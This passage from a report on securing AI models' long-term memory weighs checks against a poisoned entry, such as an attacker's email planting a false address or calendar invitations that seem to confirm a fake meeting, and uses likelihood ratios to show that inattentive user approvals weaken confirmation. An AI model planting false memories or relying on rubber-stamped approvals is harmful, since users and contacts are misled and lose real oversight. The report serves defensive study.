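Two independent trusted sources may be hard to find for a personal fact, and Louck leaves open how often they exist for routine actions. But even one good source can help. Suppose Maria's company keeps a staff directory that already lists the new address for 95% of genuine changes, and an attacker manages to alter it in one case in 1,000. If the directory lists the address in the message, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.001 = 950, far stronger evidence than anything else in these examples. If it doesn't, the ratio is about 0.05, and odds of 49 to 1 fall to about 2.5 to 1.

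The strength of this check depends on whether the record is current and independent of the message. An address book that still has Maria's old address would disagree with a genuine change as well as a false one. A calendar is often not independent, because GhostWriter's attacker could send invitations. If the calendar automatically accepted an invitation to a false meeting, it would then seem to confirm the memory entry about that meeting. An address book that adds new correspondents automatically has the same weakness.

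Sunil and colleagues recommend that before their health-records agent saves a claim that one patient's data has moved to another number, it check the claim against a database that users cannot change. They have not tested this. A hospital has such a database, but most people have nothing similar for their dentist's name or a friend's new phone number. Where a reliable record does exist, the assistant could often consult it directly when it needs the fact, instead of relying on memory.

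The original message is available more often than an independent record. *REMORA* (2026), a voice-operated memory assistant, returns each answer with its source material and withholds the answer if that material is missing. This can expose an entry that the assistant invented or garbled, and show the user who made the claim. For Maria's address, the source would be the attacker's email, which matches the entry, so comparing the two would not reveal a problem.

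### Asking the user

For many personal facts, the user is the best source and sometimes the only one, so several designs rely on the user. Xu and colleagues require a recorded confirmation from the user before a memory can support a purchase, a change of password or another action with outside effects. In their tests, no unauthorised action of this kind succeeded. But they assumed that confirmations were genuine and did not test attacks that trick a real user into confirming.

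No published study seems to have measured how accurately people judge requests to confirm a memory. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI agents' permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent failures and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31.

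The odds formula shows what inattention does to the value of a confirmation. Suppose a user checks a share c of all prompts, always judges those correctly, and approves the rest without reading them. True entries always get approval, and planted ones get it with probability 1 − c, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of:

LR = 1/(1 − c)

If c is 3/16, the share of careful readers in that small study, the ratio is about 1.2 and odds of 49 to 1 rise only to 60 to 1. If c is 0.9, the ratio is 10 and the odds rise to 490 to 1. The real value of c is lower for facts about other people, which even a careful user may not know.

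A long record of approvals is weak evidence too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. An assistant that learned to trust a sender from the user's past approvals could be relying on approvals the user gave without considering the entries.

Better approval prompts may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show little more than a one-line command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers who used an interface built around consequences approved fewer unsafe actions, understood them better and decided faster than reviewers who read a log with the same evidence. The study was small, so the difference in approvals is uncertain.

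*Semantic Commit* (2025) studied people editing an AI's memory with tools that helped them add new information to a set of stored notes and find conflicts. Eight participants said they would not trust the AI's changes without checking them by hand, yet participants sometimes relied on the tools too much. The developers made their tool report more possible conflicts, even though this caused more false alarms, because users might assume that nothing was wrong when it reported none. That risk is greatest for a fact recorded only once, since a conflict check reports nothing whether the fact is true or false.

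When the assistant prompts the user about Maria's address, it should therefore not say that it found no conflicts. It could say that the contract is about to go to an address that appears in only one email, name the account that sent the email, and suggest calling Maria on a number that did not come from that email.
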